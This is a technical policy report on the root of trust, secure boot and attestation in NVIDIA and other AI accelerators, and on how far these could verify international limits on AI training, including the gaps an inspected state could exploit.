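# Security processors built into AI accelerators and their use in verifying treaties

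## What is a root of trust, and what would a treaty ask of one?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Examples include NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend NPUs. Besides the units that do this arithmetic, an accelerator contains several small processors that start up the chip, control its power and memory, and exchange data with the server around it. On most data-center accelerators, at least one of these processors handles security. It checks the programs that the others are about to run, and on many recent chips it can also produce a signed report of what it found.

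Chip makers added these security processors for commercial reasons, mainly to keep altered software off their products and to reassure customers who rent chips in someone else's data center. Researchers who study how states might agree on limits to AI have since proposed using them to verify such agreements. If a chip can prove to an outsider what software it started with, one state could perhaps check another state's chips without seeing the secrets of its AI program. Whether that works depends mostly on what the chip's signed report covers and who holds the keys used to sign it.

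### From the root of trust to a signed report

The program that checks another program could usually have been altered too. On an accelerator, the chain of checks starts with a root of trust, which consists of a short program that the maker builds into the silicon as read-only memory and keys that the maker burns into the chip once. Nothing on the chip checks the root of trust itself. If its program has a flaw or a key leaks, every later check can fail too, possibly without any visible sign, and the maker can't patch the program because it is part of the silicon.

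The root of trust guards firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip's internal processors. An accelerator usually has several pieces of firmware, one for each component that needs managing. A server's operator can replace ordinary software at will, but the chip can restrict which firmware it runs, using two cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 or 384 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. A hash therefore identifies a file exactly, but it carries no information about the file's quality, such as whether firmware contains a back door.

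A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. The owner computes a signature over the hash of a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches that message and that key.

In secure boot, the maker signs each piece of firmware. The root of trust checks the signature on the first piece and starts it only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the next one, and so on until the chip is running. An old version with a known security hole still carries a valid signature, so chips can also use rollback protection, which Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe in *Part II* of a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA on hardware guarantees. The chip compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory and rejects versions that are too old.

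Measured boot blocks nothing. Each stage computes the hash of the next stage, which is its measurement, and records it before handing over control. A common way to do the recording uses a register R that firmware can extend but not overwrite:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function, m is the new measurement and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value of R depends on every measurement and their order. A malicious stage can add entries after its own, but the previous stage has already recorded the malicious stage's hash. It would have to break H to bring R back to the value legitimate software would produce.

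The difference between secure boot and measured boot matters most when the chip maker can't be trusted. Suppose a government pressures the maker to sign a special firmware version for one customer. Secure boot accepts the firmware because the signature is genuine, but measured boot records a hash that doesn't appear on any published list. A rival state has little reason to trust the maker's signature, so measured boot's record is more useful to it than secure boot's ability to block unsigned firmware.

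An outsider checks the record against a published list of reference values, which are the measurements that count as correct and normally come from the maker. The outsider also needs to know that the key that signed the record is in a real accelerator and not in a laptop imitating one. A certificate chain is used to show this. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The maker's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs one for the individual chip, so the outsider only has to know the root's public key in advance.

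An attestation exchange puts the pieces together. Makers differ in the details, but the generic form runs like this:

1. The verifier, which can be any computer outside the chip, draws a fresh random number and sends it to the server that holds the accelerator. This number is the nonce, a value for one use only.
2. Software on the server passes the nonce to the accelerator's security processor. The verifier doesn't have to trust this software, which can lose or garble messages but can't forge the chip's signature.
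3. The security processor collects the measurements from start-up. On some chips it also takes new ones of the current settings.
4. It puts the measurements and the nonce into one message and signs this with a private key that never leaves the chip. The result is the attestation report.
5. The server returns the report along with the chip's certificate chain.
6. The verifier follows the chain from the maker's root key down to the key that signed the report, and checks that the maker has not revoked any certificate on the way.
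7. It checks the signature, and checks that the nonce in the report is the one it sent.
8. It compares the measurements with the reference values and reaches a verdict: accept if they all match, otherwise reject.

Without the nonce, an operator could save a good report, load different firmware and keep sending the saved report. The nonce guarantees that the report is new, but the measurements in it may be old. If the chip measured its firmware at start-up and someone has since compromised the running firmware, a new report can still look clean.

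A pass therefore shows only that a chip with a key that the chip's maker has certified started up with firmware on the list. NVIDIA's reports consist of firmware and configuration measurements and include no record of the jobs the chip then ran.

This was roughly enough for the customers who first wanted the feature. A hospital, for example, might want to run a model over patient records on a rented GPU but worry that the cloud operator, or an intruder in its systems, could read the records. Chip makers offer it a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields its code and data even from the machine's administrator. An accelerator in confidential-computing mode works as such an environment and encrypts its traffic with the CPU. The hospital releases the key to its records only after the attestation exchange succeeds.

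### Three rules and 1,024 accelerators

A treaty would use this machinery for a different purpose, but no such treaty exists yet. The closest thing to a negotiation is the US-China dialogue of September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed there to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described an agenda that adds an exchange of practices for testing models and keeping humans in command. The agenda does not include chip inspection. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans must take part in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on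 human control of military SI* found no written statement that mentions this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round.

Suppose two rival states sign a treaty on AI development. One of them, the inspected state, declares a data center with 1,024 accelerators, and the other, the verifying state, has to check the declaration. The number 1,024 is easy to calculate with, but the cluster is fairly small. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, take large-scale use to mean thousands of AI chips over multiple months. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that several groups of, say, 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a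 large training run, so inspectors may have to check fairly small sites too.

Three sample rules cover most of what people propose to verify with chips. Checking each rule requires one fact about the work the inspected state declares and another about any work it does not declare.

| Rule | Fact about declared work | Fact about the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training run above 10²⁵ operations | How many operations went into each model, over all chips and all sessions | The unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run |
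| No training on chips declared for inference (running finished models) | The chips produced outputs and never updated a model's weights | They contributed nothing to a training run elsewhere |
| Only declared models served | The weights on each serving chip match a model on the declared list | No other model answered users from these chips |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If each accelerator sustains a round 10¹⁵ operations per second, the whole cluster reaches that total in about 113 days. The cluster has about 8.97 million chip-hours in a year, and a forbidden run would use about 2.78 million of them, or 31%. The inspected state therefore has to account convincingly for at least 69% of its chip-hours before the verifying state can rule out such a run at this site. If ten sites of the same size can work together,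 the run needs only about 3% of their total chip-hours, so the state has to account for about 97%.

Scher and Thiergart call this approach compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks it. The data center then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. One way to check the register is to re-run part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart concede is "a tall order".

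To keep inference chips from being used for training, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. Each group of 128 accelerators could have fast links internally and a link to the outside that is wide enough for text but too narrow for the updates that training chips exchange. The example cluster would become eight such groups. If firmware sets the limit, a measurement could in principle cover it, which makes this one of the more promising things to check with an attestation report. However, in reinforcement learning a model trains on large amounts of its own output, and producing that output is inference. A site full of inference chips could therefore comply with every bandwidth limit and still do much of the computation for a training run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may need to cover inference as well.

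The rule about declared models suits the technology best, because checking it comes down to comparing hashes of a model's weights file. Scher and Thiergart propose using trusted execution environments to show that the code and weights in deployment are the same ones that underwent safety testing. The firmware's own measurements don't cover that code or the weights, so the software that loads the weights would have to measure them, and the report would have to cover that software too. Even slight retraining changes the hash, so the inspected state would have to declare every update.

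The right-hand column of the table is harder to satisfy because it requires completeness, meaning that a record leaves nothing out. This is half of Baker and colleagues' framework. Besides confirming declared uses, states must confirm that known data centers have no undeclared uses and that nobody has hidden data centers. An attestation exchange involves only the chips that somebody connects and challenges. If the verifying state sends out 1,024 nonces and receives 1,024 valid reports under 1,024 different chip keys, it knows that 1,024 genuine accelerators exist and are switched on. It doesn't know that they are in the declared building, since a server can forward a nonce to a machine in another city. It also can't tell whether there are other chips. To address that, Scher and Thiergart turn to inspectors who count chips and install cameras, and to tracking chips through the supply chain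 from the factory on. They also discuss chips that prove their rough location by how quickly they respond to servers at known places.

### A cheat that owns the chips

The verifying state could run the same exchange as the hospital and learn much less from it. The hospital suspects the cloud operator, but it chose the software itself, so a pass confirms that its own program is running inside the shield. In the treaty case, the inspected state is both operator and customer, so it owns the chips and writes the program. If that program is a forbidden training run, confidential-computing mode will hide it from the verifying state as effectively as it hides patient records from a cloud company.

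An inspected state also has more means and motive than a cloud operator to attack the chips. A cloud operator that attacked its own customers' chips would risk its business for some data. The inspected state keeps the accelerators in its own building for years, has its own technicians and laboratories, and could gain a military or economic lead. Scher and Thiergart assume a well-resourced state adversary of this kind and judge that the trusted execution environments on existing AI chips may not be secure enough against it. Baker and colleagues count built-in chip security as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, alongside network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They think it could offer the clearest view of what chips do, but they also see severe security problems, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust.

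That last problem would come up at once between the United States and China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of NVIDIA's H200 chips, the most advanced that US licenses let them buy, because China is building up its own chip industry. If the 1,024 accelerators came from NVIDIA, the inspected state would have to worry about an American company's firmware, and if they came from Huawei, the verifying state would be relying on certificates from a company in the country it is inspecting.

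How strong the protection must be depends on the kind of cheating it is meant to stop. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert cheats, who want the benefits of both the treaty and the violation and so must avoid detection, from overt cheats, who expel the inspectors and use their chips as they like. They argue that a tamper-evident enclosure, on which interference leaves traces that inspectors can find, is enough against covert cheating. Stopping overt cheating takes a chip that permanently disables itself when attacked. With only tamper-evident enclosures, a state that promised not to train large models for five years and then left the treaty would still have 1,024 working accelerators, and its rival would learn nothing new from the broken seals.

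The argument for tamper evidence gains a lot from numbers. To finish the forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations within a year, the inspected state needs about 317 of its 1,024 accelerators full time. Suppose it has to alter each of these physically to hide the work, and that inspectors pick ten chips at random and open them. The chance that all ten are untouched is

(707/1024) × (706/1023) × … × (698/1015) ≈ 0.024

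so the inspectors find at least one altered chip with a probability of nearly 98%. They don't have to stop every attack, or even examine most of the chips. They need the cheat to expect that alterations on this scale will come to light.

This holds under conditions that a treaty would have to specify. The inspectors, not their hosts, must choose the chips. They must visit more often than every 113 days, since otherwise a state that uses the whole cluster could finish the run before anyone looks. They must be able to tell an attack from a repair, which is why Petrie and Aarne include rare false alarms among their design goals. Some accelerators in any cluster will be broken and return no report, so the treaty also needs a rule for chips that don't report, such as requiring the inspected state to hand them over. If the state refuses, the treaty can treat the refusal as a sign of violation,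 which Baker and colleagues note is already the practice in nuclear non-proliferation.

The calculation also assumes that cheating leaves physical evidence, which a software attack does not. Somebody who finds a flaw in the firmware, or in the root of trust beneath it, can exploit it on all 1,024 accelerators over the network, and inspectors would find no damage even if they opened every chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore set a stricter standard for non-invasive attacks, requiring the system to withstand them outright because they scale.

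## Which security processors sit on an NVIDIA data-center GPU, and how does it start up?

Someone looking for a single software flaw that works on all 1,024 accelerators would probably begin with the firmware that starts the chip. Several processors take part in starting an NVIDIA GPU. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), each GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small cores based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor design. Only a few of them matter for security, and their roles have changed between GPU generations. The relevant generations are Ampere (the A100 of 2020), Hopper (the H100 of 2022), Blackwell (the B200 and its relatives) and Rubin, which NVIDIA describes as ramping into full production.

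NVIDIA publishes little about these processors, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed their roles on the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They added logging to the public parts of the driver, the software through which a server's operating system controls the GPU. They also put modified libraries in front of some closed parts and compared the traffic they captured with NVIDIA's patents.

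### The processors and their jobs

The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the GPU's own root of trust on Hopper and Blackwell. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power, without help from the server's CPU, and no other firmware may run until it has established the chain of trust. The FSP also has an interface for reading and changing chip-wide settings, which NVIDIA calls knobs, such as confidential-computing mode and the configuration of NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Knobs can be changed without changing the firmware, so two GPUs with identical firmware can behave differently. A treaty that depends on a setting therefore needs a report that covers the setting as well as the firmware.

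NVIDIA introduced the GPU System Processor (GSP) with Turing, the generation before Ampere. The GSP initializes the GPU, allocates its resources, and communicates only with the driver's kernel modules, which run inside the operating system. Its main firmware is the GSP Resource Manager (GSP-RM). In confidential-computing mode, the GSP also agrees on encryption keys with the driver.

SEC2 is an older security engine. On Ampere it checks and starts the GSP's firmware. On an H100 in confidential-computing mode, SEC2 decrypts data from the CPU, verifies that nobody has altered commands on the way, and wipes memory after use. It can't encrypt anything.

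The copy engines, which move data into and out of the GPU's memory, handle most of the encryption in confidential-computing mode. They encrypt whatever leaves the protected part of that memory, and decrypt and check whatever enters. The H100 exposes eight copy engines to the driver. Each has four keys, two for the operating system and two for ordinary programs, with one key in each pair for each direction of traffic. Copy engines are not involved in checking firmware at start-up.

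Some boards carry another chip, outside the GPU, that starts before any of these. It is a CEC1736 from the American chip maker Microchip, and NVIDIA calls it the external root of trust. In *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, an answer that Gu and colleagues attribute to an NVIDIA engineer explains why NVIDIA added it. The external chip controls the board's flash memory, where firmware is stored, and updates to it, so it made sense to have it check the contents as well. It can also attest to itself and to the flash over the server's separate management connection, without involving the server's operating system. This is attractive for inspectors, but they would also have to trust a second company's chip.

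*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) also infers that the H100 presumably has some secure memory. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL attributes secure boot to this chip, and rollback protection depends on secure memory. It is unclear how much of that memory is free, for instance to store a count of used licenses.

### How an Ampere GPU starts

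Ampere has no FSP. Its start-up relies on Falcon cores, small NVIDIA processors that can run code at several privilege levels. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, heavy-secure code can reach nearly everything on the chip, and the hardware itself checks its signature. Light-secure code has fewer rights, and it's mainly heavy-secure code that verifies and loads it. The sequence is roughly this:

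1. After a reset, a program called FWSEC runs on the GSP in heavy-secure mode. It loads initialization code onto the GPU's power-management processor.
2. The driver reads FWSEC from the firmware stored on the board and has the GSP run it with a further command. FWSEC then sets up a write-protected region of GPU memory, which neither the CPU nor light-secure code may do.
3. The driver loads a program called Booter into SEC2. SEC2's boot ROM, a program fixed in the silicon, checks Booter's signature and runs it in heavy-secure mode.
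4. Booter checks GSP-RM and starts it on the GSP in light-secure mode.
5. SEC2 now needs its own everyday software, but the CPU can't load light-secure code and GSP-RM lacks the rights to do it. The GSP therefore interrupts GSP-RM, briefly runs a heavy-secure program that loads SEC2's software, and then goes back to GSP-RM.

The driver directs most of the startup, although it runs on an untrusted CPU. It can't insert its own code because each program needs a valid signature. However, every heavy-secure program has unrestricted access to the chip, so an exploitable bug in FWSEC or Booter could be enough to compromise every later stage.

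### How Hopper and Blackwell start

On the newer generations the FSP takes over most of the work, and the driver's part shrinks to delivering files and one message:

1. On boards with the external root of trust, that chip checks the FSP's firmware.
2. The FSP starts from its own boot ROM, which checks the firmware a second time.
3. The driver waits for the FSP to finish. In the Linux driver code that NVIDIA (2026) published, it looks every 10 milliseconds and gives up after five seconds.
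4. The driver takes two files from its own package, GSP-FMC and GSP-RM, and puts them in ordinary, unprotected server memory. GSP-FMC is the GSP's "first mutable code", meaning the first code it runs that NVIDIA can still change after manufacture.
5. The driver sends the FSP a message with the address of GSP-FMC, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key, a signature and some start-up parameters.
6. The FSP copies GSP-FMC, verifies the signature and allows the code to run.
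7. GSP-FMC copies GSP-RM into GPU memory, verifies it there and starts it on the GSP.

In the last two steps, the GPU copies the files out of server memory before checking them, because the operator could otherwise swap them between the check and the copy.

The driver's message includes the public key, so checking the signature against that key alone would not stop an operator from sending its own firmware with its own key and a matching signature. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The FSP must therefore compare the key with something fixed in the chip, most likely a hash of NVIDIA's key, but the Linux documentation does not describe this step. The paper also says that hardware prevents any change to loaded firmware until the next reset. This makes a start-up measurement a more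 reliable guide to the state of a running chip, though an attacker who finds a bug may be able to misuse the firmware without changing it.

SEC2's place in the start-up sequence is less clear. The forum answer puts it last, after the GSP. According to a comment in NVIDIA's driver code for Hopper and Blackwell, this start-up path doesn't use SEC2, unlike the one on Turing and Ampere. Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's main driver that, from Blackwell on, SEC2 can also start the GSP in much the same way as the FSP does. These accounts are compatible if Blackwell supports more than one start-up path, but a verifying state would want NVIDIA to confirm which one a given chip uses.

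### What outsiders can read

Start-up combines code from three places: the silicon, the board's flash memory and the driver package.

| Code | Where it comes from | Does the GPU check a signature? | Public source code? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boot ROMs of the FSP, GSP and SEC2 | Silicon | No, it is fixed | No |
| FSP firmware; FWSEC on Ampere | Flash memory on the board | Yes | No |
| Booter on Ampere; GSP-FMC on Hopper and Blackwell; GSP-RM on all three | Driver package | Yes | No |
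| Kernel modules of the driver | Driver package | No | Yes, in the open version |
| CUDA runtime and the driver's user-mode part | Driver package | No | No |

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its open kernel modules with every driver release. Blackwell and later GPUs require these modules, as does confidential computing on any generation. An outsider can therefore read exactly what the driver sends to the FSP, but can't read the code that determines whether the FSP accepts it.

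This split is awkward for a treaty because the public code runs on the server, where the inspected state can modify it, while the code an inspector would most like to read runs on the GPU and is available only as a binary, if at all. A measurement can confirm that a chip runs a particular version of GSP-RM, but neither state could compile that version from source and compare hashes.

The GSP's firmware ships with the driver, so an inspected state that updates its driver usually updates the firmware too, and the list of reference values has to keep up with this routine maintenance. NVIDIA's notes also mention proprietary kernel modules with "GSP firmware mode disabled", so on older generations the state may be able to do without GSP-RM. Any treaty function inside GSP-RM would be useless on a chip whose owner could choose such a driver. Blackwell seems to close this loophole because it requires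 the open kernel modules, which NVIDIA says depend on the GSP.

### What the GSP can see and control

Proposals to put treaty logic on the accelerator usually rely on processors like the GSP. The two main reasons, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are that processors on the chip have direct access to its state and are harder to tamper with than a separate part.

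The GSP can access GPU memory that confidential-computing mode closes to the server's administrator. Gu and colleagues intercepted the calls between the driver and GSP-RM and decoded 1,588 types of command. They also logged every memory transfer through the GSP during one life cycle of a confidential virtual machine, the shielded software environment that uses the GPU, and counted 453 reads and 3,941 writes. For a read, the GSP encrypts data from GPU memory and leaves it where the driver can fetch it.

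The GSP also becomes more important in confidential-computing mode because the server loses most of its direct access to the GPU. Gu and colleagues' scanning program read all 4,194,304 positions in the address range through which a server reaches an H100's control registers. In normal mode, 7.94% of them returned a value, compared with only 1,042 (about 0.02%) in confidential-computing mode. The driver also had to go through the GSP for memory transfers it could otherwise have made directly.

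None of this shows that the GSP has access to the computation itself. In Gu and colleagues' breakdown of data paths, CUDA programs go through SEC2 and the copy engines, not the GSP, though they could not establish the details because the CUDA software is closed. The GSP probably has information on which software holds the GPU and how much memory it has, which would help with a register of chip-hours. To count the operations in a training run, it would need more data, such as readings from the GPU's performance counters. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA turns these counters off in full confidential-computing mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing. A separate developer mode keeps the encryption and leaves the counters on.

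On Ampere, GSP-RM runs in light-secure mode and has fewer privileges than heavy-secure code on the same processor. An attacker who compromised either FWSEC or Booter, which rank above GSP-RM, could therefore switch off a rule written into it.

### Which processor signs the report?

Public accounts disagree on which processor handles attestation. Speakers at NVIDIA's 2023 developer conference said the FSP does. In NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 handles it and, as Gu and colleagues read them, is the only processor allowed to use the secret identity key in the chip's fuses. But when Gu and colleagues examined the certificates from an H100, the device's identity certificate corresponded to the GSP's boot ROM. The forum answer also points to the GSP, whose firmware has one partition that handles attestation messages and another that signs them.

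The certificate is the best evidence because it comes from a working chip, whereas companies write patents to cover many possible designs. So the GSP probably signs on the H100, and the patents may describe a plan from when SEC2 was the main security engine. Gu and colleagues think it makes no difference to security which processor signs, because users must trust all of them anyway. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who accepts NVIDIA's firmware as a whole, but a state that wants to examine the code that can use the signing key has to know which code that is.

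One open problem of verification that Baker and colleagues list is to develop dedicated hardware for secure boot and confidential computing that is open-source and thoroughly vetted, and to get it adopted in leading AI chips. Hopper and Blackwell already have dedicated hardware for secure boot. Their FSP is a security processor with its own boot ROM, and the GSP's firmware can't run without the FSP's approval. But outsiders can't inspect the FSP's design.

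If the GSP signs the attestation reports, the signing code shares a processor with the large program that manages the GPU, and only the processor's partitions separate them.

### What Rubin changes

The changes NVIDIA describes for Rubin are mostly to the system around the GPU. On Hopper, a confidential virtual machine can use all eight GPUs of a server, but the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, but the limit is still eight GPUs. The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected environment to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and encrypts traffic between CPUs and GPUs, between GPUs, and on connections to other devices. Hopper and Blackwell also need an Intel or AMD processor with confidential-computing features, while the new rack uses NVIDIA's own Vera CPU, which has these features.

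NVIDIA also promises broader attestation that checks CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and "the running workload" against reference measurements that NVIDIA supplies. The workload check would interest a treaty negotiator most, but while NVIDIA can publish reference measurements for software it distributes, it has none for a training program that a state wrote itself. A match could show that the rack runs a known NVIDIA software package, but a secret program would not match any of NVIDIA's reference measurements. NVIDIA also offers a version for sites without an outside connection, which a military data center would probably insist on.

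A rack-wide report also has to show that the rack's components belong together. In a June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, listed as one of the industry's unsolved problems how to bind separate components into one trusted system, so that nobody can relay a message to a different chip or substitute one part for another.

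## What does an NVIDIA attestation report say, and who vouches for it?

The H100 is the best NVIDIA GPU for following a single report, because Gu and colleagues intercepted the certificates and reports of a working H100. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, a single Blackwell GPU goes through the same steps and produces a result with the same structure.

### One report, from key to verdict

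During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into the fuses of each GPU. This device identity key is permanent and unique to the chip, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes it as inaccessible to software, firmware and the host server. A separate attestation key signs the reports. The GPU derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of specific firmware, and the device identity key signs a certificate for it.

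Because the key is derived this way, a chip that starts with a different firmware version gets a different attestation key. The certificate also contains an identifier for the firmware, and the verifier checks that it matches the report. Someone who stole the attestation key of a chip with old, flawed firmware therefore couldn't use it to show that the chip now runs a repaired version.

A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies the certificates for the attestation key and the device identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. A tampered driver could deliver a false root with a false chain below it, so the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It then queries an NVIDIA server through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP)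 to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

The report contains 64 measurement records. Each has a measurement specification, a size and a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware in the board's flash memory. The verifier uses these version numbers to download two files of reference values from NVIDIA. NVIDIA calls each file a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) and signs it under its own certificate chain. The verifier compares the records with the values the files allow, and a single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

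The version numbers that select the reference files come from the report under examination, so the verifier compares a GPU that has old firmware with the old firmware's values. The GPU can pass as long as NVIDIA still publishes that file and has not revoked its certificate, so a verifying state would want to set its own minimum version. A genuine GPU with genuine firmware can also fail if the reference service has no file for its firmware version, and inspectors would then have to explain a false alarm. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a prospective buyer pointed to a report that the service had no file for one H200 firmware version.

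The file for the "driver" also covers only part of the driver. A user in another thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, described compiling and loading a modified version of the driver's kernel module and finding that the check still passed. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. The inspected state could therefore rewrite the part of the driver that runs on its own server without changing the GPU's report.

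Passing attestation has no automatic effect on the GPU. In confidential-computing mode, the driver blocks work until the user or the user's management software marks the GPU as ready. A cloud customer can use this step to keep data off a GPU that failed attestation. On a treaty cluster, the inspected state's own administrators would mark the GPUs as ready, so they could still use a GPU that failed.

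### Thirty-one claims and no computation

The verifier puts its findings into a token, a signed file of named statements that NVIDIA calls claims. Version 3.0 of the list in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* has six claims about the token as a whole, including the overall result, and 31 about each GPU. They sort as follows:

| Subject | Claims | What they cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | 8 | Hardware model, unique ID, manufacturer's ID, the chip's certificates and their revocation status, the report's signature |
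| Firmware | 3 | Driver version, VBIOS version, whether the measurements match |
| Reference files | 13 | Whether the verifier could fetch and read the files, their signatures and certificates |
| Secure boot | 1 | On or off |
| Debug state | 1 | Debug facilities on or off |
| Freshness | 2 | The nonce, and whether the report contains the right one |
| Wiring | 1 | Connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs with each other (optional) |
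| The token itself | 2 | Who issued it, whether the verifier could parse the report |

None of the 31 claims describes a computation by its program, model, number of operations or the time the GPU spent working, and versions 1.0 and 2.0 had no such claims either. NVIDIA likewise describes GPU attestation as cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. The wiring claim comes closest to the treaty rule about bandwidth between groups of chips, but it covers only connections to NVSwitches, not the network to other servers and sites.

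The token also reduces the comparison of all the measurements to a single claim of "success" or "fail" and contains no firmware hashes. That is convenient for a cloud customer, but a verifying state that keeps its own list of acceptable firmware would need the GPU's original report.

A sample token that Intel (2026) published shows another dependence on NVIDIA. The certificates of its two Blackwell GPUs are valid until the end of the year 9999, but those on the reference files expire in October 2027 for the VBIOS and December 2027 for the driver. If these dates are typical, NVIDIA would have to renew its signatures during a five-year treaty, even if nobody changed the firmware.

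### What the CPU contributes

In confidential-computing mode, the server's Intel or AMD processor measures the confidential virtual machine that uses the GPU and signs its own report. The GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware, while the CPU's can cover the software that controls the GPU. The user who had modified the kernel module concluded that the CPU's attestation would have to detect such a change, possibly with Linux mechanisms that check files against known hashes.

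At present, any evidence about a training program would therefore have to come from the CPU side, and the verifying state would have to trust Intel's or AMD's keys as well as NVIDIA's. It would also have to insist on a configuration that cloud customers don't always choose. NVIDIA offers AI labs with dedicated servers a type of deployment that keeps out the building's owner but treats the lab's own host software and administrators as trusted. Under a treaty, the inspected state would be in the lab's position, so this deployment would treat that state's software and administrators as trusted.

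Outside verifiers can combine the CPU's and GPU's reports. Intel Trust Authority, Intel's cloud attestation service, checks the CPU's report itself, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, and inserts NVIDIA's token into its own. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service returns an error instead of a token. Intel can also check GPU reports with its own verifier, but that verifier still needs NVIDIA's reference files and revocation data. Intel's token therefore adds a second signature to the GPU's attestation but hardly any independent evidence about the GPU.

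### Three jobs for one company

NVIDIA certifies the chips, publishes the values that count as correct and announces which certificates are no longer valid. A government that can compel the company could influence the verdicts through any of these roles.

The verifying state doesn't have to rely on NVIDIA's verdict, however. Its own experts can check the signatures and compare the hashes, and they could study or replace NVIDIA's attestation software, whose source code is public. But they can't tell from a certificate whether NVIDIA issued it for a real chip. If the state does the checks itself, it no longer needs NVIDIA's server, though the company's three jobs stay the same.

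NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a program that runs on the customer's machine and compares the GPU's measurements with reference files. The program gets those files and the revocation status from NVIDIA's cloud. The GPU can sign a report without contacting NVIDIA, so inspectors could bring nonces into a data center with no internet connection, carry out the reports and certificates, and do all the lookups from their own offices.

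For on-site checks, NVIDIA has a program called Trust Outpost that stores copies of the reference and revocation data. Its terms require a paid license for commercial use of confidential computing. Stored data also weakens the revocation check, because an answer signed earlier can't contain the new nonce that the verifier normally sends to NVIDIA's revocation server. A treaty that allows stored data would have to set a maximum age for it, and during that time a chip could still pass after NVIDIA revoked its certificate.

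### Which chips, and in which mode

The H100 was the first NVIDIA GPU with confidential computing, and Red Hat (2026) counts Rubin as the third generation after Hopper and Blackwell. The H800 and H20, which NVIDIA adapted for China under US export rules, also have the feature. NVIDIA (2025) lists minimum firmware versions for both in the August 2025 release notes for its trusted-computing software. A reply in the forum thread *Does H800 support HCC?* confirms support on the H800 and refers the user to the same tools as for the H100. Alibaba Cloud documents confidential servers with one or eight NVIDIA GPUs, and its example starts one in Beijing. So NVIDIA hardware in a Chinese data center could respond to an attestation challenge.

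Whether a GPU must be in confidential-computing mode to attest depends on the chip. In the forum thread *Signing a message using private key on GPU without restricting/interrupting workloads*, mark-cooper asked whether a GPU could use its attestation key without entering the mode, which requires a reset, and was told that it can in principle. NVIDIA's current attestation software has a separate route for GPUs outside the mode. Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service for operators of large clusters, attests GPUs this way, but only from Blackwell on. A cluster of H100s may therefore still need to switch to confidential-computing mode.

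Requiring confidential computing mode everywhere would be a heavy demand on a training cluster. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the mode as incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets GPUs exchange data with network cards directly instead of through the server's main memory. Large training runs depend on fast traffic between servers, so the inspected state would have a legitimate reason to object. The mode hinders inference less. In NVIDIA's own benchmark of a large language model on Blackwell GPUs, it reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load.

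Performance counters work in developer mode, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation. Under NVIDIA's standard checks, an inspector of these chips therefore cannot have working counters and a passing report at the same time.

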